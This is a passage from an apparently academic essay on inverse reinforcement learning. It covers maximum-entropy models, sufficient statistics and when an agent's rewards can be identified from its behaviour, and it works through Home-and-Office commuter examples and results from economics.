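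The search for θ again computes the policy, compares its expected counts with the observed ones, and adjusts the weights by the difference. Gleave and Toyer prove that each adjustment also moves the weights in the direction that increases the expected log-likelihood. When all demonstrations start in the same state, that log-likelihood is the demonstrator's expected reward minus V at the start, plus a constant, so the value function replaces the log-partition function. With a finite record, the two methods are only approximately equivalent, because the chance outcomes in the record may not match the true probabilities. The likelihood method also works with more complicated rewards, such as a neural network, but the argument from matching feature counts no longer applies.

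Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper handled random outcomes differently. It multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·F(τ)) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other cases it can go badly wrong, because a high enough reward can make up for any odds, however poor. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can reach a goal by a safe route in two moves or try a shortcut, which has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the goal in one move and otherwise ends in disaster. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and disaster gives a reward of −100. With a discount factor of 0.1, the safe route is worth 0.1 and the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average.

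The older formula gives the safe route a weight of exp(0.1) ≈ 1.11, the lucky shortcut ½ exp(1) ≈ 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut practically zero. The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut 55 per cent of the time and almost always be lucky. No policy could produce these outcomes, since half of all shortcuts end in disaster. An agent that maximises reward plus causal entropy would almost never take the shortcut.

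### Does the older model assume a shortsighted agent?

Cao and colleagues make a different criticism, that the trajectory model tacitly assumes a myopic agent. The model weights each path by the product of exp(reward) over its steps, while an agent's policy weights it by the product of π(a | s) over the same steps. Equating the factors at each step makes π(a | s) proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward, which is how an agent would choose if it ignored the future.

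The ln 3 example cannot test this, because both places are worth the same after the first move, so a farsighted agent behaves just like a shortsighted one. Suppose instead that the feature is the number of times the agent *stays* at Home, again with a weight of ln 3. The paths "stay, stay", "stay, go", "go, go" and "go, stay" then have weights of 9, 3, 1 and 1. Paths that begin with "stay" have 12 of the total weight of 14, so the model predicts that the agent will stay on the first move with probability 12/14, or about 0.86. A shortsighted agent would stay with probability 0.75.

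A farsighted entropy-regularised agent gives the same answer as the trajectory model. With one move left, its value is ln(3 + 1) = ln 4 at Home and ln(1 + 1) = ln 2 at the Office. On the first move, staying is therefore worth ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12 and going is worth ln 2, so the odds of staying are 12 to 2.

Gleave and Toyer prove that this holds whenever each action has only one possible outcome and the starting state is fixed. The logarithm of the policy is the reward plus the value of the next state minus that of the current state. When these terms are summed along a path, the values cancel as potentials do in potential shaping, leaving the total reward minus V(s₀). The trajectory model therefore describes a farsighted agent, with Z = exp(V(s₀)). Cao and colleagues mistakenly compare the factors one step at a time, although the model normalises over whole paths. They accept in their appendix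 that the trajectory model agrees with their entropy-regularised agent when transitions are deterministic.

Cao and colleagues have a better case when outcomes are random. A policy depends on the average value of the possible next states, but a path contains only one of them, so the values no longer cancel in general. They still cancel if every possible outcome of an action has the same value, as when the value function is constant, which Cao and colleagues associate with shortsightedness. But an agent can care about the future without caring which of an action's possible outcomes occurs, so the hidden assumption is better described as indifference to luck.

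Shortsightedness can also arise when a method is free to choose any reward for each state and action. Such a method may return log π(a | s), the reward that fits the policy when every state has a value of zero. Cao and colleagues show that one version of the trajectory model, in which rewards can vary over time, generally returns a reward of this kind when outcomes are random.

### An explicit log-partition function

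With causal entropy, computing the log-partition function usually means working backwards through the value function. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit formula for a different setting, mean-field games, which model a population so large that each agent responds only to how the whole population is distributed over the states. The observer knows the long-run average of each feature and the population's distribution, which stays constant over time.

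Instead of choosing a policy directly, they choose the long-run share of time spent on each pair of state and action. Gleave and Toyer note that their version of the problem is not convex in general, meaning that a search could stop at a false peak. Using shares of time makes it convex, because the matching constraints become linear. Write m(s) for the population's share in state s. The solution gives each pair a share proportional to exp(ℓ(s, a)), where

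ℓ(s, a) = log m(s) + α·φ(s, a) + η(s) + Σ β(s′)(P(s′ | s, a) − m(s′)), summed over s′.

The multipliers α are the reward weights, while η and β keep the population's distribution at m. The dual to minimise is

log Σ exp(ℓ(s, a)) − α·F̄ − Σ η(s)m(s).

The first term is the log-partition function, which is now a sum over pairs of states and actions. With 100 states and five actions, the sum has 500 terms, whereas there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 actions.

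The formula also lets us check whether the weights are unique. The curvature of the dual is the covariance of the features, the transition probabilities and indicators of the state. If some combination of these never varies, the dual is flat in that direction and different multipliers fit equally well. Alkır and colleagues therefore prove uniqueness only after removing constant shifts in η and β, and only if the remaining quantities vary independently enough. This condition is demanding, since counting dimensions shows that it can hold for at most one feature if every state has two actions. It also always fails when one feature duplicates another.

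They also prove that the recovered policy is an equilibrium for the population's true reward. The proof reuses Abbeel and Ng's argument that the policy earns the same reward as the observed one because it matches the features. The proof doesn't require α to equal the true weights.

### Good predictions, uncertain motives

The strongest argument for maximum entropy is that its predictions minimise the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit the data, as Gleave and Toyer point out. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. In the two-move example, the expected loss is 1.12 whichever of the three distributions in the table is the true one. Any other prediction would have an expected loss above 1.12 for at least one distribution with the same average count.

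Ziebart and colleagues tested their model using over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route.

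A Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes optimal behaviour after each choice, reached 77 per cent. The two models give different probabilities even when all routes are equally good. Suppose that one road from a junction leads straight to the destination, while another later forks into two routes. Maximum entropy gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational driver chooses evenly at each junction, so the direct route gets one half and the others one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect, since routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. But their own rule also has the odd consequence that if a mapmaker divides one road into two parallel ones, the model predicts that more drivers will go that way.

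The improvement over the Boltzmann-rational model was small but statistically significant. It is evidence that the weights help to predict routes, but weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted. For example, the fitted model adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which helps to penalise routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may dislike such routes, or the added time may only correct for something that the other features miss.

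The weight of ln 3 has the same limitation. It depends on the bonus for randomness having a weight of 1, since an agent with twice the bonus and a weight of 2.20 on being at Home would behave identically. It also depends on the agent making each choice as the model describes. An agent that chooses one place for the day, and picks Home three times in four, has the same average count of 1.5. If this agent goes to the Office on its first move, the maximum-entropy model gives it a 75 per cent chance of going Home on the second, but it is certain to stay at the Office.

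## Why can a sufficient statistic leave the goal open?

A program that fits reward weights to feature counts uses nothing else in the record. If its model of the agent is an exponential family, the counts are a sufficient statistic, so the rest of the record adds no information about the weights. But several different goals may still fit the counts, and the model may be wrong.

### Fisher's factorisation criterion

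Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of a sufficient statistic around 1920, along with a way of recognising one. Let x be the whole record, T(x) a summary of it and θ the unknown parameters. The summary is sufficient exactly when the probability of the record splits into two factors:

p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) h(x).

The factor g depends only on the parameters and the summary, while h can depend on any detail of the record but not on the parameters.

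To see why this works, take the probability of a particular record given its summary. It equals p(x | θ) divided by the total probability of all records y with the same summary. All of these share the same g, which cancels and leaves

h(x) / Σ h(y).

This doesn't contain θ, so once we know the summary, the remaining details provide no further evidence about the parameters. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) gives an equivalent Bayesian definition, in which a summary is sufficient if it leads to the same posterior as the full record for every prior.

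In an exponential family, g is exp(θ·F(x))/Z(θ) and h is the base term b(x), so the statistics F(x) are sufficient. For example, suppose the agent starts at Home and makes two moves, with a weight θ on the number of moves that end at Home. If that number is 1, the agent either stayed and then left, or left and then came back. Given a count of 1, each sequence has probability one half for every value of θ, so knowing which one happened adds no information about θ.

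The criterion allows g to be the same for different parameters. For the machine that tosses two hidden coins, g depends on the biases only through their product, so the number of heads can be sufficient without determining the biases.

### When the statistics add up to a constant

Suppose we describe an ordinary coin with two weights, θ₁ for heads and θ₂ for tails. The probability of a sequence of n flips with h heads and t tails is then exp(θ₁h + θ₂t)/Z. Since h + t = n, adding 5 to both weights multiplies the exponential by exp(5n) for every sequence. It also multiplies Z by exp(5n), so the probabilities don't change.

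This happens whenever some weighted sum of the statistics is constant. If c·F(x) = k for every possible record, then for any number u,

exp((θ + uc)·F(x)) = exp(uk) exp(θ·F(x)),

and the factor exp(uk) cancels against the same factor in Z. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, proved the converse. If θ and θ′ give the same distribution, taking logarithms gives

(θ − θ′)·F(x) = log Z(θ) − log Z(θ′).

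The right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so a weighted sum of the statistics is constant. Natural parameters that can take any value are therefore identifiable exactly when the only constant weighted sum is the one with all weights zero.

Dudley calls a description of the family minimal if neither the statistics nor the parameters have a redundancy of this kind. Any redundant description can be made minimal by removing statistics. For the coin, we can stop counting tails. A statistician loses nothing, since the distributions stay the same. But if the weights are supposed to be an agent's rewards, removing one means assuming it is zero.

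Rewards with one feature for each state and action have this redundancy. Suppose the agent makes three moves, starting and ending at Home, and each action always works. The taxi trips that Ziebart and colleagues studied also had known start and end points. Only four paths are possible. The last column gives their probabilities if staying at Home has a reward of ln 3 and everything else has 0:

| Path | Home, stay | Home, go | Office, stay | Office, go | Probability |
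|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay, stay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27/34 |
| Stay, go, go | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/34 |
| Go, go, stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/34 |
| Go, stay, go | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/34 |

Every path has as many trips home as trips out, so we can subtract 5 from the reward for leaving Home and add 5 to the reward for leaving the Office without changing the probabilities. This is potential shaping without discounting, with a potential of 5 at Home and 0 at the Office. Adding the same amount to all four rewards also has no effect, because the total number of moves is constant. The data can therefore determine only two of the four rewards.

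The same argument works for any number of states. Shaping changes a path's total reward by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is constant if every run has the same first and last states, so shaped rewards then give the same distribution. If runs can end in different states, the potential of the last state acts like a final bonus, which the observer can detect in principle. But with a discount factor of 0.5, after 20 moves that bonus is only about a millionth of the potential.

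### What a prior adds

A Bayesian observer gets an answer even here, but part of it comes from her prior. Let u be the amount of shaping in the reward, and let η stand for everything about the reward that affects the distribution. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the likelihood L depends only on η. For any given η,

p(u | η, data) = p(u, η)L(η) / ∫ p(v, η)L(η) dv = p(u | η).

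The likelihood cancels. Once η is known, the posterior for u is exactly what the prior said it would be.

For example, suppose we subtract u from the reward for every trip out and add it to the reward for every trip home, and the observer's prior for u is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of η. After a million runs, her posterior for u is the same normal distribution. If she had started with a mean of 3, it would still be 3. The runs can change her beliefs about u only if her prior links u to η, perhaps because she expects people who like being at home to dislike commuting. Marchand's estimate for one of the hidden coins changed in this way.

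Programs that return a single reward have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the three-move example, trips out and trips home are equally frequent in both the observed and the expected feature counts, so each step of the search for the weights changes their rewards by the same amount. If both rewards start at 0, they stay equal. The program will then report that the agent values both journeys equally, but only because the programmer gave them the same starting value.

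### Two agents with the same average

A statistic is sufficient only relative to a model. Consider two of the agents with an average count of 1.5 in the two-move example: the day planner, which picks one place for the whole day, and the coin tosser, which stays at Home first and then tosses a coin. Here are 1,000 typical runs of each, next to what the maximum-entropy model expects with a weight of ln 3:

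| Moves ending at Home | Day planner | Coin tosser | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | 500 | 562.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 375 |
| 0 | 250 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Total at Home | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Under the model, the likelihood of either record is

exp(1500θ) / (1 + exp(θ))²⁰⁰⁰.

The runs show obvious differences in the two agents' behaviour, but the two likelihoods are equal for every θ. The model therefore assigns both agents the same weight, and no prior on θ can separate them.

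The missing information is in the details that sufficiency lets us ignore. Those details are very good evidence about whether the model is right, even though they would be no evidence about θ if it were. Under the model, the probability that none of 1,000 runs has exactly one move ending at Home is (5/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁰⁴. An observer who kept only the total of 1,500 couldn't make this check.

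Adding a feature can help. The average squared count is 3 for the day planner and 2.5 for the coin tosser, while the model's expected value is 2.625, so a model that also matched this average would separate them. It would still not distinguish "stay, go" from "go, go", although the coin tosser takes the first path and never the second. Recording how often each complete path occurs would solve the problem for any model of independent runs. That takes only four numbers here, but with 20 moves there would be more than a million possible paths to record.

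*Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) notes that a statistic may be sufficient for maximum-likelihood estimation but not for some other kinds of estimation.

### Luck in the record

When outcomes are random, feature counts may not be sufficient even if the model is right. Under maximum causal entropy, the log-probability of an action is its value minus the value of the state. Without discounting, the log-probability of a run is therefore

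Σ [θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ)],

plus the environment's own part, which doesn't involve θ. Here V also depends on how many moves remain, and is zero after the last one. If we add and subtract the value of the state that the agent actually reached, most of the values cancel, leaving

θ·F(τ) − V(s₀) + Σ (E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ₊₁)).

The first two terms depend on the record only through the feature counts and the starting state. The last sum is the gap between the expected and realised values of the next states. It is zero if every action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise it depends on both θ and which outcomes occurred, so in general the feature counts are not sufficient.

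Suppose the road is unreliable, so that an attempt to leave Home fails half the time. The agent starts at Home and makes two moves, and the only feature is the number of times it chooses to stay at Home. Compare two runs:

- The agent tries to leave, fails, and tries again.
- The agent leaves successfully, then stays at the Office.

The feature count is 0 in both runs. They begin with the same choice, and the first attempt was equally likely to succeed or fail. On the last move, an agent at Home tries to leave with probability 1/(1 + exp(θ)), while an agent at the Office picks each action with probability 1/2. Apart from the environment's probabilities, the run with the successful departure is therefore (1 + exp(θ))/2 times as likely as the other. This ratio is 1 if θ is 0 and 2 if θ is ln 3, but Fisher's criterion requires it to be the same for every θ.

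The difference arises because, after the failed attempt, the agent had a second chance to stay at Home and turned it down, which is evidence that it doesn't much like being there. The agent that reached the Office never had that chance. With θ equal to ln 3, the gap is −0.35 in the run with the failed attempt and +0.35 in the other.

Because of this gap, matching feature counts and maximising the likelihood agree only approximately on a finite record, as Gleave and Toyer found. Matching the counts still leads to the right weight in the long run, but it doesn't use all the evidence. In this example, with θ equal to ln 3, an observer who matches the counts needs about 6 per cent more runs than one who uses the full likelihood to reach the same precision.

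Counts of states and actions don't have this problem. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent took action a in state s. The log-probability of the record is

Σ N(s, a) log π(a | s), summed over all s and a,

plus terms that don't involve the reward. These counts are therefore sufficient. (If the policy depends on how many moves remain, the observer needs a separate set of counts for each number of remaining moves.) This holds for any reward function, even a neural network, because the reward affects the record only through the policy. In a grid of 100 squares with five actions, 500 counts are enough for a record of any length. But they are evidence only about the policy, which leaves the values of the 100 squares free.

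### When does a short summary exist?

A sufficient statistic that stays the same size as the data grow is convenient, but many kinds of data don't have one. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem describes when one exists. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Georges Darmois published a version in French in 1935, about a year before the papers by Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman.

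Suppose we draw n independent observations from the same distribution, which belongs to a known family. If k numbers are sufficient for the parameters, and k is smaller than n, then the family must be an exponential family with at most k statistics. Dudley's version requires that

- the possible observations form a connected open region, the same for every parameter;
- the densities are positive and continuous throughout that region;
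- the summary is continuous, and is sufficient for all samples without exception;
- if k is more than 1, the densities also have bounded, continuous first derivatives.

The proof is short for a smooth one-number summary of two observations. Let r(x, θ) be the logarithm of p(x | θ)/p(x | θ₀), where θ₀ is any reference value. By Fisher's criterion, r(x₁, θ) + r(x₂, θ) depends on the observations only through the summary. It must therefore be constant along the same curves in the (x₁, x₂) plane for every θ. The slope of such a curve is −r′(x₁, θ)/r′(x₂, θ), where the prime means the derivative with respect to x. So this ratio cannot depend on θ. If we hold x₂ fixed, it follows that r′(x₁, θ) is some function of θ times some function of x₁. Integrating gives

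r(x, θ) = c(θ)F(x) + d(θ),

which is the logarithm of an exponential family with the single statistic F.

The conditions are necessary. If a distribution is uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest observation is sufficient however large the sample, but the family is not exponential, because the range of possible observations depends on θ. Jeffreys left out the condition that this range be fixed when he stated the theorem in his book. Without continuity, we could fit two numbers into one by alternating their digits, turning 0.25 and 0.71 into 0.2751.

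Dudley also gives an example in which observations fall either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The sum of two observations also shows how many came from the upper interval, since it is below 2 if neither did, between 2 and 4 if one did, and above 4 if both did. The sum alone is therefore sufficient for a family that needs two statistics.

### Small worlds and learning agents

The theorem places no restriction on the family when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. The number of times each outcome occurred is then a sufficient statistic for independent observations, whatever the family. Suppose the probability of staying at Home follows an arbitrary rule, such as ½ + ¼ sin θ. The number of visits to Home and the number of times the agent stayed there are still enough to estimate that probability. So a short summary in a small grid is no evidence that the agent is Boltzmann-rational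 or follows the maximum-entropy model. *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families* (Denny, 1972) proves a version of the theorem for countable sets of outcomes, but its conclusion concerns an infinite set of samples, which a finite set of outcomes cannot produce.

Learning agents are outside the theorem for a different reason, since what they do today depends on what happened before. Suppose someone chooses between two cafés every day. Let D be the number of good coffees she has had at the first café minus the number at the second, and suppose her log-odds of choosing the first are θD, where θ measures how much she cares about good coffee. Let y be 1 on days when she chooses the first café and 0 on other days. The log-probability of her choices is

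Σ [θDₜyₜ − log(1 + exp(θDₜ))], summed over the days.

One number, the total of Dₜyₜ, is enough for the first part. The second part depends on which values of D occurred and how often. As she keeps drinking coffee, D can reach values it has never had before, so the summary has to grow. No summary of fixed size is sufficient, even though she has only one unknown parameter and two options. We could treat D as part of the state and go back to counting states and actions, but then the number of states has no limit.

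### Wentworth's generalisation

John Wentworth extended the theorem to data that are not independent. He starts with a causal model, in which each variable depends directly on a few others, called its parents. The probability of the data is then a product of factors, one for each variable given its parents. If D numbers summarise all the information about the parameters θ, the product must have the form

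P(x | θ) = exp(f(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ)) × (factors without θ) × (exceptions) / Z(θ).

Apart from the exceptions, this is an exponential family, for a reason similar to the one for independent data. The log-likelihood is a sum of many terms, each involving only a few variables. If D numbers determine the whole sum for every θ, nearly all the terms must affect it through the same D totals. Only a limited number of variables, together with their neighbours in the causal model, can be exceptions. With independent data there are at most D exceptions, and if the variables also have the same distribution, swapping them shows that there need be none.

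For a Markov decision process, each action depends directly on the current state, and each state on the previous state and action. Every number in the summary then allows at most seven exceptions. If three numbers summarise a record of 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, at most 21 of the 2,000 factors can be exceptions. (Wentworth's proof needs continuous variables and smooth functions, so this would apply to a car's position and steering angle but not to the moves between Home and Office.)

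The result is much weaker for an agent that learns from its whole history. Each action may depend directly on everything before it. Every variable is then a neighbour of every other, and the exceptions can include the entire record.

Wentworth's theorem also assumes that a short summary exists. It gives no reason to expect one for a particular agent, and it cannot identify the agent's goal, because f(θ) may be the same for different rewards. It also doesn't provide what Adam Shimi has called "sufficient statistics for goal-directedness", which are meant to help judge whether a system has a goal at all. The parameters don't have to describe a goal; they could be the friction in a machine or the temperature of a gas. The states of a gas at a fixed temperature follow an exponential family in which the statistic is energy, and low-energy states are individually more likely, but we don't normally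 conclude that the gas has a goal of reducing its energy.

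## Which further observations narrow the goal down?

Observing an agent in a different environment can separate its immediate rewards from the value of the states its actions lead to, because the rewards stay the same while that value changes.

In the Home and Office example, two agents with different goals both stayed at Home with probability 0.8 and left the Office with probability 0.6. If a driver brings them straight back whenever they leave Home, the agent that likes staying there will stay with probability 0.75, and the agent that dislikes the trip out and likes the trip home will stay with probability 0.89. An observer who knows the original policy can work out all four rewards, up to a constant, from this new probability.

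### Two discount factors

Observing a second agent that values future rewards differently can also narrow the goal down. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can usually recover a reward function, up to a constant, from the behaviour of two entropy-regularised agents that share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. The observer has to know both discount factors and the weight λ on randomness.

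Suppose a second commuter has the same rewards as the first, but a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5. She stays at Home with probability 2/3 and leaves the Office with probability 3/7. Let h and o be the values of Home and the Office to the first commuter, and h′ and o′ their values to the second. With λ = 1, each policy gives a formula for every reward, and the two formulas must agree:

- Home, stay: ln(4/5) + h − 0.5h = ln(2/3) + h′ − 0.9h′
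- Home, go: ln(1/5) + h − 0.5o = ln(1/3) + h′ − 0.9o′
- Office, stay: ln(2/5) + o − 0.5o = ln(4/7) + o′ − 0.9o′
- Office, go: ln(3/5) + o − 0.5h = ln(3/7) + o′ − 0.9h′

Subtracting the "Home, go" equation from the "Home, stay" equation, and then the "Office, stay" equation from the "Home, stay" equation, leaves only differences between values:

ln 4 − 0.5(h − o) = ln 2 − 0.9(h′ − o′)

ln 2 + 0.5(h − o) = ln(7/6) + 0.1(h′ − o′)

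The solution is h − o = −1.39 and h′ − o′ = −1.54. If we set the reward for staying at the Office to 0, the other rewards are 0 for staying at Home, −2.08 for leaving Home and 1.10 for going home. These commuters dislike the trip out and like the trip back. If the second commuter had stayed at Home 84 per cent of the time and left the Office 67 per cent of the time, the same steps would have given h − o = 0.61, and we would have concluded that both commuters like staying at Home.

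The observations now determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. Adding 1 to every reward raises both of the first commuter's values by 2 and both of the second's by 10, so neither commuter's behaviour changes.

We haven't used the "Office, go" equation, so it can serve as a check. It holds only if the product of the odds of staying at Home and the odds of staying at the Office is the same for both commuters. Here the products are 4 × 2/3 and 2 × 4/3, which both equal 8/3. If they differed, no shared reward could explain both policies.

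### When are two environments different enough?

Cao and colleagues state their condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a count of independent equations. For each action a, let T_a and T′_a be the tables of next-state probabilities in the two environments, and put the matrices

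[ I − γT_a , I − γ′T′_a ]

on top of each other, one for each action. With n states, there are 2n unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the whole matrix, its number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. The two commuters need a rank of 3, and they have it.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is that however the states are scored, unless all the scores are equal, there must be some state where the agent's choice of action changes the expected score of its next state. The commuters always have such a choice, so any two different discount factors would have worked.

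In Rolland and colleagues' tests, the rank was high enough in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions. Real problems are often less favourable because they contain things the agent can't influence, such as the weather, which economists call exogenous variables. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of agents or environments is enough to identify the reward. For example, adding a bonus for sunny days to an agent's reward never changes its choices, because its actions don't affect the chance of sun. A commuter who loves sunshine therefore behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about it. This ambiguity does no harm until the commuter can affect the weather she experiences, perhaps by moving to a sunnier town.

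An observer can often predict behaviour without identifying the reward. If watching a third agent in a new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the first two provide, then every reward that fits the first two agents gives the right policy in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with changing wind. After they had observed four agents, each with a different distribution of winds, observing more agents added no information about the reward. The inferred reward was wrong, but it gave the right policy for a new distribution of winds.

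Assumptions about the reward can also replace missing observations. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, and could recover all three weights exactly.

Under the stronger assumption that the reward depends only on the state, one agent's policy in a single environment can be enough. But the assumption may be false. No such reward fits the first commuter, because Home would have to be worth 2.77 more than the Office to explain her choices at Home, but 0.81 more to explain her choices at the Office.

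### Agents with a deadline

An agent with a deadline can reveal its reward in a single environment. The future doesn't matter on the last move and matters only a little on the one before, so the agent faces the same choice under different conditions.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this is enough. They assume that the run has a fixed starting state and a known length, that the rewards stay the same throughout, and that each action has one outcome. The policy then determines the total reward of every path, up to a constant. Whether it also determines the individual rewards depends on the map of possible moves. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the lengths of the loops on the map must have no common divisor greater than 1, and the run must be long enough. A single option to stay put meets the first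 requirement, because it is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

In the Home and Office example, two moves from Home are enough. The last move shows how much the agent prefers staying to going in each place. The first move shows how much more it values making the last move from Home than from the Office, so the rewards in the two places can be compared.

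Now suppose the agent must switch between Home and the Office on every move and can only choose between bus and train. Every loop then has an even length. Ignoring discounting, we could add 1 to both rewards at Home and subtract 1 from both at the Office without changing any choice. The observer could therefore learn whether the agent prefers the bus, but not whether it prefers Home.

Random outcomes can also prevent us from inferring a reward from behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' example, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so an agent behaves the same whether or not one state gives 10 more reward than the others. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes, provided that the agent's actions can sufficiently vary the expected time it spends in each state.

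### Letting the observer design the test

So far, the observer has taken whatever environments were available. Amin and Singh ask how quickly she could learn the reward if she could choose the environments. They assume the agent always acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state.

The observer first looks for the best state. She pairs up the states and, in each state, lets the agent either stay forever or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's policy reveals the better state of every pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst state in the same way.

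She then makes it impossible for the agent to leave the best and worst states. In every other state, she offers a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. She raises α if the agent prefers the gamble and lowers α if the agent prefers to stay. The α at which the agent is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

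She can run this search in all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, she needs about 21 experiments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. However, the scheme relies on the agent making every choice correctly, because one mistake can permanently send the search in the wrong direction.

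Most experimenters can choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh propose always choosing the one that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. This rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to get within ε of what the best possible strategy guarantees with n experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

They tested the idea in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, on average.

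### What economists do instead

Economists can rarely change people's environment to see how they would act, so they usually fix the undetermined rewards by assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person's choices look random because she has temporary preferences that the economist can't observe. For one common distribution of these preferences, her policy has the same form as an entropy-regularised agent's, and the same number of rewards remain undetermined.

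Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that an economist must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the present and future preferences for one reference action. The data then determine the rewards of all the other actions. But different choices for these assumptions would fit the data equally well and give different rewards. The data don't determine even the discount factor, since a model of someone who ignores the future can always explain the same choices.

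Researchers often set the reward of the reference action to zero in every state. For the first commuter, with a discount factor of 0.5, the explanation we get depends on which action is the reference. If staying is worth 0 in both places, she again dislikes the trip out (−2.08) and likes the trip back (1.10). If going is worth 0, staying is worth 1.02 at Home and −0.04 at the Office, so she likes staying at Home.

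Some predictions don't depend on this choice, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show. For the commuter, the two models give these probabilities of staying at Home:

| Change | Staying is worth 0 | Going is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A toll takes 1 from the reward for leaving Home | 91% | 91% |
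| A subsidy halves the cost of leaving Home | 62% | 80% |
| A driver brings her straight back | 89% | 73% |

The toll changes both models by the same amount, so they still agree. The subsidy is a percentage of a cost that is 2.08 in one model and zero in the other, so it changes only the first. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that behaviour is always predictable when rewards change by known fixed amounts or when an option disappears. It is generally not predictable when the transition probabilities change or when one group gets another group's rewards.

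They give a more realistic example of the subsidy problem, using a model of firms entering and leaving a market. An economist estimating the model might assume that fixed costs are zero. The firms then look very profitable, so the model needs high entry costs to explain why more don't enter. It therefore exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of those costs. If the economist instead assumes that a closing firm's assets are worth nothing, the estimated entry costs may be too low or even negative, and the model may predict a change in the wrong direction.

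Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American farmland and found some of the missing information in land prices. A field's price measures its value function, which choices alone don't reveal. Using these prices, they rejected an earlier model's assumption that certain costs of switching between land uses were zero. Their model and the earlier one predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

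### Identifiable in principle, but not in practice

A goal can be identifiable and still be very hard to estimate. For the two commuters, finding h − o involves dividing by the difference between their discount factors. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and 1,000 observed moves from each, the standard error of h − o is about 0.2, small enough to distinguish −1.39 from 0.61. If the second factor were 0.51, the standard error would be about 9.5, and the observer would need about 2,000 times as many moves to bring it back down to 0.2.

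This is weak identification: the data would determine the answer if there were no end to them, but a realistic amount hardly narrows it down. Cao and colleagues point out that it depends on how close the equations are to being redundant. (Kim and colleagues use "weak identifiability" for something else, knowing the total rewards of paths but not necessarily the separate rewards.)

Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make redundant equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for this case, which requires the equations to be independent by a margin that grows with the possible error. I would trust that margin more than the rank alone.

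More data can fix weak identification, but not a true lack of identifiability. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* illustrates the second problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose he regards any share below 0.4 as unfair and accepts such an offer only if it exceeds F + I, where F is his dislike of unfairness and I is what he expects to gain later from a reputation for toughness. His choices can reveal at most the sum F + I, say 0.2.

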